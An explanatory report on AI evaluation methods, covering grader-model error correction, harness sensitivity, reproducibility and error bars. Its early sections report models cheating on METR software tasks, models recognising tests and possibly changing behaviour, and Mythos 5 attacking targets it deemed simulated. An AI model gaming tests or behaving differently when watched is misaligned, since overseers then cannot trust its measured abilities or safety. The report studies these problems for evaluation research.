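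Even if reviewers find every case of cheating, they still have to decide how to count each one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

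| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these treatments is fully satisfactory. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. That method also produced an estimate far longer than the tasks, in a range where METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which made the interval enormous.

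METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks. Under METR's normal rule, the model would rank roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but that ranking depends on how METR counts cheating as well as on the models' abilities.

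Publishing all three estimates at least let readers see the problem. A better remedy would be to close the loophole, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules may well help. But new runs take time and money, and a capable agent may find another loophole. UK AISI would prefer developers to train models not to cheat, but it doubts this will be easy, since researchers reported such behaviour in leading models more than a year before its study.

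### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two dangers. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that it reaches the public without adequate safeguards. It might also behave well in a test of its propensities and badly once in use.

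A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it has changed its behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, which made them look less safe than they were in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did have an effect, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

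A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line stating that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line told the model the purpose of the test as well as that it was being tested, so the finding may still be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

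Developers could report this effect routinely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness affecting a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's report gives little information on whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may still recognise them as tests. They can also compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only for situations that occur often enough in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids artificial test settings, but it may reveal a problem only after the model has caused harm.

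Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model thinks the situation is fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the hacking test behind UK AISI's July incident. Mythos 5 often concluded without good reason that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

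## Using language models as graders

Many benchmarks use one language model to grade another's replies, much as UK AISI used one to look for cheating.

A matching rule is enough when a right answer can take only a few forms, as with a number or a multiple-choice option. If the reply is a program, the evaluator can run tests on it. Neither approach works for a letter to a customer. Two good letters may share hardly any words, so someone has to judge them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score, rather than the ones they care about.

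Bean and colleagues found model graders in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed, the latest of which date from 2024. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) puts the share at 25.8% for January to August 2024, 35.5% for 2025 and 40.3% for 2026. The two studies drew on different collections, so only the rise within the newer study is good evidence of growth. Direct human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7% between 2024 and 2026.

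Much of the appeal of using language models as graders is their low cost. A person who takes five minutes to grade each reply would need about five months of full-time work to grade 10,000. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 graders. At those prices, having a model read 10,000 grading prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost between $3 and $100.

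### From rubric to verdict

A model grader needs a rubric, which describes what earns a high or a low score. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a question about where statisticians decided to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. On a scale of 1 to 10, the answer "The areas with the least bullet holes" might get a 3 because it leaves out the reasoning. An answer that explains that aircraft hit in those areas often didn't return would get a 9 or 10.

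The evaluator puts the question, the reply, the rubric and perhaps some graded examples into a prompt. The grader writes a verdict, and the harness extracts the score and averages it over all replies. The rubric can be a checklist, like the one in Epoch AI's real-work study. In another common design, the grader picks the better of two replies, and the result is a win rate.

Small choices in this design affect how closely the grader's scores match people's. *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, has its graders score each criterion separately so that one odd score doesn't affect the others. Decimal scores matched human ratings better than whole numbers, which bunched together. The benchmark uses the two models that agreed best with people as graders, to reduce the influence of either one's bias. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that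 models agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

### How grader errors change a score

Suppose a model's replies are correct at a true rate p. The grader passes a share s of the correct replies (its sensitivity) and fails a share c of the wrong ones (its specificity). The rate it reports will be:

observed rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

A grader with s = 0.95 and c = 0.85 passes 95% of correct replies and 15% of wrong ones. If a model's true rate is 60%, correct replies contribute 0.57 to its measured rate and wrong ones contribute 0.06, for a total of 63%. A model with a true rate of 30% measures 39%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 24 because grading errors multiply every gap by s + c − 1, which is 0.8 here. This grader overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it.

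An evaluator who knows s and c can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the first model this gives (0.63 − 0.15) / 0.8, or 60%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model graders.

To estimate s and c, people have to grade a sample of replies, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the result. With 100 correct and 100 wrong replies in the sample, the corrected 60% has a margin of about 5 points either way, however many replies the model grades. If the same people had graded 200 random replies without using a model, the margin would be about 7 points, so this grader is worth using. A grader with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 would give a margin of more than 8 points, which is worse than using no model.

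Lee and colleagues calculate that if half the replies are right, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong replies has to be correct at least 85% of the time to beat human grading on the same number of human labels. If 90% of the replies are right, the threshold rises to about 93%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

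The correction also doesn't help when the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that catches roughly a fifth of the faults in conversations with a transaction agent. If it flags 10% of conversations with no false alarms, dividing by a fifth gives a true rate of around 50%. In one batch it flagged none, and the corrected rate is still zero, so only human checks could show how many faults it had missed.

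### When the correction points the wrong way

The formula works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the ones people checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide which pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968 on the checked sample, and the researchers applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. The sample contained no pairs written by two human reviewers, so the researchers call the transfer to those pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

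Comparisons between models are less reliable. Suppose model A writes convincing wrong answers and model B's mistakes are obvious. The grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is lower for A. The evaluator measured specificity only on a third model, where it was 0.85, and uses that figure for both A and B.

| Model | True rate | Actual specificity | Observed rate | After correction |
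|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.70 | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| B | 55% | 0.95 | 54.5% | 49.4% |

Model B is 5 points better than model A, but the grader scores A 8 points higher. The correction divides every difference by 0.8, including differences caused by the grader's errors, so it widens A's false lead to 10 points. It magnifies these differences more when the grader is weaker.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure on real data. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with an answer key, and Gemma was 4.8 points better by that key. When Mistral Large graded the answers, Gemma seemed 12.7 points worse. Correcting for the grader's errors with one set of error rates for both models made Gemma seem 33 points worse, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference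 near zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

For Gemma's answers, s + c − 1 was only 0.09, so the grader could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Fiedler wants evaluators to report this figure for each model they compare, and to weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models. Calculating it requires human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from using a language model as the grader.

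### Position, length and a model's own work

Graders have known biases, which make their error rates differ between the models they grade. One is position bias, where the order of two replies can decide which wins. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four graders compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Norman and colleagues found a median rate of about 9% on MT-Bench, a set of replies with expert preferences, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The size of the effect therefore depends on both the task and the grader. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that graders preferred the first reply in all five languages it covers, more strongly in English than in Hindi.

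When a language model judges which of two answers is better, evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of comparisons but removes most of the advantage an answer gets from appearing first or second.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for all 21 graders), though they used a single prompt and warn against generalising. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete. *PRIMEAPE* avoids this difficulty by comparing graders with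 people. On average, the graders favour longer replies by 4.7 points more than people do. The figure is 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models favour length slightly less than people do.

Ansari and colleagues mainly studied self-preference. Each model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about the same without a rubric. It was slightly smaller when the graders saw which model had written each answer, so they were probably responding to a familiar style rather than a name.

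Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which grader was most mistaken. But the graders can't all have been right, because they gave their own answers an average place of 3.4, and the average place of eight answers has to be 4.5. An evaluator can avoid the most obvious conflict by choosing a grader from a different company than the models under test, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families.

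### Checking a grader

Developers often cite a grader's rate of agreement with people as evidence that it is reliable. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.51. The researchers attribute this gap to chance, but that seems to be only part of the reason. If the three verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie) were equally likely, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The two figures also seem to cover different pairs, since the 84.9% leaves out those the experts judged to be tied and the kappa probably includes them.

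A grader that does well on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, where replies are objectively right or wrong. Evaluators therefore need to check a grader on a representative sample of the replies it will grade, as the International Network recommends.

Repeating the test does not reveal whether a grader favors one position. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time (0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. An unbiased grader would have chosen each equally often.

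### UK AISI's framework

UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, from July 2025, summarises a way to check the grader and evaluate the models in one analysis. The method, which Dubois and colleagues set out in full, breaks each score into parts:

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

The sum places a reply on a continuous scale, and the analysis estimates the cut-offs that turn it into a grade from 1 to 10. This avoids assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

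In the paper's example, a researcher and a model each grade 100 replies, half from model A and half from model B. The grader effect shows that the grading model is stricter than the researcher, and the model effect shows that A is better than B. General strictness does little harm to the comparison, because it lowers both models' scores. The last term matters most in a comparison, because it measures whether a grader favours models from its own family. Evaluators can add terms for length or for individual questions, and a hierarchical version handles larger groups of graders.

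The framework can also separate bias from noise. In one simulated case, the graders agreed less than chance would predict, but agreement rose substantially once the analysis adjusted for each grader's usual strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in strictness, which an evaluator can correct, rather than from erratic grading.

All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence about real graders. The method also needs human grades for each model under test. If two model graders disagree about model A and no person has graded A's replies, the analysis can measure the disagreement but can't determine which grader is right.

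### Combining a few human ratings with many automatic ones

Another approach, called prediction-powered inference, measures the grader's average error directly, without using s and c. Suppose a grader passes 63% of 10,000 replies. People check a random sample of 200 and pass 58%, while the grader passed 62% of the same 200. The grader's pass rate was 4 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 59%.

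The grader can treat other models differently without biasing the estimate, because the sample comes from the model under test. But evaluators can't safely reuse an old sample. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the true pass rate has changed since people graded the sample. The error formula still works in that case, as long as s and c stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a method that uses human labels to calibrate a grader's continuous scores. The method needed fewer labels than the formula, but it was off by up to 14 points when the pass rate shifted, while the formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

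Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many replies people should check. For pass-or-fail grades, with e as the share the grader gets wrong, the best share to check is:

√[(grader's cost / human cost) × e / (p(1 − p) − e)]

Suppose a human grade costs $5, an automatic one costs a cent, and half the replies are correct. If the automatic grader is wrong 10% of the time, people should check about 4% of the replies. If it is wrong 20% of the time, they should check about 9%. Once it is wrong about a quarter of the time, this method gains nothing from the automatic grades, and people should do all the grading. When 90% of a model's replies are correct, that limit falls to about 9%, so evaluators need better graders as models improve.

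People can also check more of the replies that the grader is likely to get wrong, as long as the calculation weights each checked reply to offset its chance of being selected. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this saves the most human checking when some replies are much harder to grade than others. But the evaluator first has to learn which replies are hard, and graders' estimates of their own uncertainty are imperfect.

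### When the human graders disagree

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth, but experts often disagree. When a second expert read some of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review, the two readers' agreement was equivalent to matching on about 76% of yes-or-no questions. No More Marking's *The black box of AI assessment* reports that AI judges of school assessments tend to agree with each other more than human judges do. This consistency is an advantage, though models can also agree because they share a bias.

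Human disagreement also makes a good grader look worse than it is. If two experts each give the right verdict on 90% of replies, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with each other 82% of the time, and a perfect grader will agree with either of them only 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to know how often their experts agree before they can interpret a grader's agreement with them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a RAND tool for testing graders, cites earlier research in which model graders approached human-level agreement on open-ended text.

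Several experts can grade each reply and resolve their disagreements, but only if they can tell whether the reply is right. For problems too hard for experts to judge this way, AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a proposal to accept an answer unless someone can point to a specific mistake that others can check. Early results on difficult mathematics suggest that this method can still rank models usefully, although it accepts a wrong answer if nobody finds the mistake.

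## Why the same model gets different scores

Even with a grader that everyone trusts, two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and publish different scores. An early case involved LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in February 2023. Its score on the MMLU exam questions was much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's published results. That June, Hugging Face reported results from three versions of the test. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, 63.6% with the code of MMLU's creators, and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used.

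The three versions scored the model's answers differently. The creators' code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM checked whether the model's most probable next token was the right letter, so the model could also lose the point by starting with another word. EleutherAI's version compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. The prompts also differed slightly. These differences affected the ranking of models too. Falcon 40B, a model from Abu Dhabi, beat LLaMA 65B in EleutherAI's version but lost to it in the other two.

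A result like this can be reproducible in three senses: a rerun gives the same score, another team's setup gives the same score, or the conclusion still holds. Rerunning EleutherAI's code would have given about 48.8% again. But Stanford's setup gave a score 15 points higher, and the conclusion that Falcon was the better model didn't hold when the setup changed.

### Where the differences come in

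Two teams' scores can drift apart at seven points, roughly in this order:

1. Model version. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and another company may host a compressed copy that runs more cheaply.
2. Prompt format. One team labels the options with letters and another with digits, or one shows worked examples and another doesn't.
3. Option order. Some models lean towards the first or last option, so shuffling the options can change the answer.
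4. Sampling. A model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, but replies can still vary, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is handling at that moment.
5. Scaffold. An agent's tools, memory and stopping rule affect how far it gets.
6. Answer extraction. The strict and flexible rules for GSM8K can find different answers in the same reply.
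7. Scoring method. A harness can check what the model wrote or compare how probable the model finds each option.

Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, rescored four models from other teams under one common setup to compare them with their own. Across 18 comparisons, the median gap between the new and published scores was about two points, which gives an idea of how large these differences usually are.

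Two of the gaps were about 13 points. Dream-7B's developers had reported 57.9% on HumanEval, a programming test, but the model scored 44.5% in the common setup. The developers had sampled at random, allowed 512 tokens and used a program to clean up the code before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B fell from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP, another programming test. Its developers had used a different version of the test, with 378 problems and no worked examples, while Xue and colleagues used 500 problems and three examples.

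### Twenty-six ways to ask the same questions

Different teams' evaluations usually differ in several ways at once. To isolate the effect of the harness, Parupudi kept the models and questions fixed in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026). Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all at temperature zero. Parupudi calls the data a fragility grid because it records, for every question, whether each model's result changes with the setup.

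In 24 of the 26 setups, the model writes its answer. These setups combine four prompts with six orders of the options. The other two use likelihood scoring: the harness shows the model the question without the options, calculates how probable each option's text is as a continuation, and picks the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length. None is meant to cause mistakes, and Parupudi considers all 26 defensible.

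Gemma4-31b scored 31% in one setup and 89% in another. Four models each came first in at least one setup. Mixtral-8x7b ranked 11th of 12 in Parupudi's reference setup and first in another.

Both likelihood setups put an unusual model on top. Without these setups, only two of the four winners remain. The other two won by one question and by three, which is effectively a tie. But at least 36 of the 58 points between gemma4-31b's best and worst scores remain when the model writes its own answers. That minimum comes from the setup with digits as labels and one particular order of the options, where gemma4-31b ranked below the top two and so scored no more than the runner-up's 52.5%.

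Parupudi's records of the winners and their margins also show which choices mattered for this model:

| Prompt | gemma4-31b's score across six option orders |
|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 87.3–88.6% |
| Letters in parentheses | 81.5–82.5% |
| Letters, with an instruction to read carefully | 74.2–75.2% |
| Digits | 52.5% or less in at least one order |

Shuffling the options moved the score by about a point, while changing the prompt moved it far more. Answer extraction may well explain part of the prompt's effect. The harness cut every reply off after eight tokens and counted it as wrong if it contained no letter or digit in the expected form. Of the four prompts, only the best one ended by telling the model to answer with just the letter. A model that started with an explanation, or gave a letter when the harness expected a digit, lost the point even if it had the right answer.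 Parupudi counts these replies with the wrong answers, so the scores don't separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to follow the format.

Across all 12 models, likelihood scoring lowered performance the most. On average, models got 60% of the questions right in every option order, 40% with every prompt, and 31% under both likelihood scoring and the reference setup. Strong models were not less sensitive to these changes, since the model that ranked first in the reference setup had the widest spread.

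Parupudi also argues that the harness determines the order of neighbouring models. Neighbours were practically tied on the questions where neither model's result changed across the 26 setups, though Parupudi doesn't claim that they are equally able. The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can differ on such a question only if one is right in all 26 setups and the other is wrong in all 26, including setups in which a good model scores 31%. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair.

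A better reason to distrust the ranking is that the winner changed with the format. With plain letters, gemma4-31b won in every option order, by at least 158 questions, but with digits qwen3-14b won in every order, by at least 91. An evaluator could easily have chosen either format.

### Rerunning and rewording

Scores can be very stable when nothing in the setup changes. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash through their providers' services. On each of 150 items, the model received a request and some software functions, and had to call the right functions with the right values. Over ten runs at temperature zero, the outcome varied on one item for Llama 8B, three for Llama 70B and four for Gemini, or 0.7% to 2.7% of the items.

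The researchers then reworded the requests in four ways that kept the meaning, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same requests, and they recommend spending money on rewordings instead of more reruns.

These ratios seem to compare two different quantities. The rerun figure is the spread of differences between whole-test scores, while the rewording figure appears to be a spread over single items. The rewording figure is about 19 points for Gemini, which can't be a spread between whole-test scores because Gemini's accuracy stayed between 79.7% and 81.7% in all four versions. Single items vary much more than averages, because averaging lets gains on some items cancel losses on others. If the changes are independent, averaging over 150 items shrinks the spread about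 twelvefold.

Chen and colleagues also give the rerun spread over single items, in an appendix, and warn that it isn't comparable with the whole-test figures. Using it for both sides of the comparison shrinks the ratios considerably:

| Model | Published ratio | Ratio with both spreads over single items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | about 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | about 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | about 1.7 |

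For the large Llama, rewording the request therefore made no more difference than rerunning it, but for the small Llama it made clearly more difference. Rewording changed the whole-test score by at most two points for all three models.

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of wording and random sampling in a larger experiment. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, with five random samples for each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates of disagreement were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left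 little room for disagreement.

Language models wrote and checked the rewordings, so some rewordings might have changed the meaning. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic check on about 97% of the 1,072 pairs of wordings they reviewed, so such errors probably explain little of the difference.

Rewording thus causes more variation than rerunning, but in that example it causes about two or three times as much, not 58 times. It also affects results on single questions much more than it affects averages. In the main experiment of Faghih and colleagues, with about 20 models, the typical model's result depended on the wording for 37% of MMLU questions and 55% of TruthfulQA questions. Yet the models ranked in nearly the same order by their average over all wordings as by their score on the original wording.

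### When the harness hardly matters

*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found very small differences between setups. In each of its 150 tasks, an agent sorts scattered records, such as notes from several meetings, into a hierarchy of folders. The researchers paired nine models with five scaffolds, which they call harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and one from DeepSeek. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the folders match how the source had organised the records.

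No scaffold changed the nine models' average score by more than 0.7 points, while the models' averages across scaffolds differed by up to 27.2 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest in every scaffold.

This is consistent with the fragility grid, because the two studies varied different things. All five scaffolds let the agent read the records and move them. The scoring program then checked the finished folders but ignored their names, so the wording of an agent's final message didn't affect its score. In Parupudi's study, by contrast, a model had to give its answer in a particular form within eight tokens.

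The setup matters most when it determines whether a good answer counts, or when it stops the model before it can finish, as the time limit on Terminal-Bench did. The choice of setup should matter much less if every setup gives the model what it needs and the scoring depends only on the result.

The small averages in *InfoOrgBench* also hide some larger differences. Claude Haiku 4.5's score varied by 5.3 points between scaffolds. On the meeting notes alone, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 77.8 in DeepSeek's scaffold and 70.3 in Codex. The range of 27 points partly reflects the choice of models, which included a small one from 2025 and much newer ones.

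Two similar models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were about one point apart on average. Haiku led in four scaffolds and Terra in the fifth. Ou and colleagues warn that differences of about one point are no larger than the variation between identical runs, so neither model has a convincing lead.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

The same study shows that a model's average score can be much steadier than its scores on individual tasks. Ou and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times in Codex with identical settings. The three averages differed by at most 0.4 points, but the score on a single task changed by an average of 5.9 points between runs. On 37% of the tasks, the best and worst scores were more than ten points apart.

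A researcher comparing models can rely on the average, but a customer who gives an agent one task gets one run. Two agents can both succeed 80% of the time, one by always solving the same 80% of tasks and the other by having an 80% chance on every task. With five attempts at each task, the first agent solves 80% of tasks at least once and the same 80% all five times. The second solves nearly all tasks at least once but only 33% all five times.

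The first agent is better for work that nobody checks, such as sending refunds, and the second is better for work that a program can check, such as code with good tests. This is why τ-bench, the benchmark of customer requests, reports success over repeated attempts.

Such reversals are common among similar models. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs of models with nearly the same average score across different wordings. In about half of these pairs, one model led if a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other led if all five had to succeed. They also found that repeating one wording makes a model look more dependable than it is. The share of questions with five successes out of five was between 0.5 and 11.3 percentage points lower when they used five different wordings than when they repeated one wording five times.

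In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) treat consistency between runs as one part of reliability, alongside coping with small changes in the task, failing predictably, and avoiding severe errors. They found that recent gains in agents' capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Better average scores are therefore not enough evidence that an agent has become dependable.

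### Does the ranking survive?

A conclusion can also depend on which items are in the test and how the evaluator combines the results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) examines Sarkar's own ranking of eight models. Each model read a prompt and listed its parts, such as rules and conditions. The models were ranked by how well each one's lists agreed when it got the same prompt again.

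To test the ranking, Sarkar redrew the set of prompts at random 10,000 times, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all, and ranked the models again each time. The ranking proved to be good evidence of which model was worst, but not of which was best. The last model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, while the top two each kept their places in only 68% and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The model in first place had completed only three prompts, while the one in second place had completed 22.

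Some models had received the same prompt in more than one round of testing, so Sarkar had to decide which results to keep. Keeping those from the round with the larger time budget gave perfect agreement in 27.6% of model-prompt combinations. Keeping the earliest results gave 20.5%, and three models changed rank. Both rules are reasonable, but a reader who saw only the final table couldn't have known that Sarkar had to choose between them.

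An earlier version of the study reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the test software stopped waiting for a reply after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the DeepSeek and Zhipu models may have been too slow. Sarkar withdrew the finding but couldn't confirm the cause, because the provider no longer offered those models.

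### When nobody can repeat the test

The provider also withdrew four of the eight ranked models on 15 July 2026, after Sarkar had finished the measurements on 11 June. When Sarkar checked in August, ten of the 15 models named in the study were gone. The model in second place was one of them, so nobody can use the same service to test the top two on more prompts and settle which is better.

An evaluator who requests a withdrawn model gets an error message, but a provider can also change a model and keep its name. A later evaluator may then get different scores and blame chance or the other team's setup. Sarkar couldn't rule out such changes, because the service gave no way to verify which model had answered. Chen and colleagues recorded the model name that the provider returned with every reply and set their software to stop the experiment if the name changed, but this catches only changes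 that the provider reports.

Saved outputs let people check an analysis without running the models again, but they can't show whether a new run would give the same answers. Sarkar had kept 293 raw replies and could use them to check the models' accuracy and correct mistakes in the analysis. Parupudi has published whether each model answered each question correctly in every setup, so anyone can recalculate the results in about ten seconds.

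Open-weight models are easier to retest because an evaluator can keep a copy of the files, but the software that runs the model also has to stay the same. When Faghih and colleagues reran several models to measure how much their answers varied, they left out LLaMA 3.1 8B because they had produced its original answers with a different version of that software.

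## Error bars, sample size and cost

A benchmark contains only a few of the questions it could have included, so a score would be uncertain even if every harness produced the same one. Another set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different result. An error bar estimates how large that difference could be. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

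### How far off one score can be

For a pass-or-fail test, the calculation needs only the score p and the number of items n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 200 items has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the model's long-run score. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items, so 800 items give about ±2.8 points and 3,200 give about ±1.4.

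The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while grouping them by passage gave 1.34, about three times as much.

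Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that agents' results can also vary more from run to run than this kind of formula predicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 82% and model B scores 78% on the same 200 items. Their standard errors are 2.7 and 2.9 points. If we ignore that both models answered the same items, the standard error of the gap is √(2.7² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points.

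But both models found many of the same items easy or hard, and those items don't help to separate them. The models disagree on only 20 items, of which A solved 14 and B solved six. A paired analysis uses the difference on each item:

standard error of the gap = √(disagreements − (A's wins − B's wins)² / n) / n

This gives √(20 − 8²/200) / 200, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for A's lead, which was −3.8 to 11.8 points, narrows to −0.3 to 8.3. Pairing doesn't add to the cost of the evaluation, but it requires both models' results on every item, not just the two averages.

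Even the paired interval includes zero. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need about 480 items for an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point gap.

Miller recommends making this calculation before the test. Under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. That figure assumes that the models' answers don't vary randomly. If they vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, and each model answers each question once, the number rises to about 3,900.

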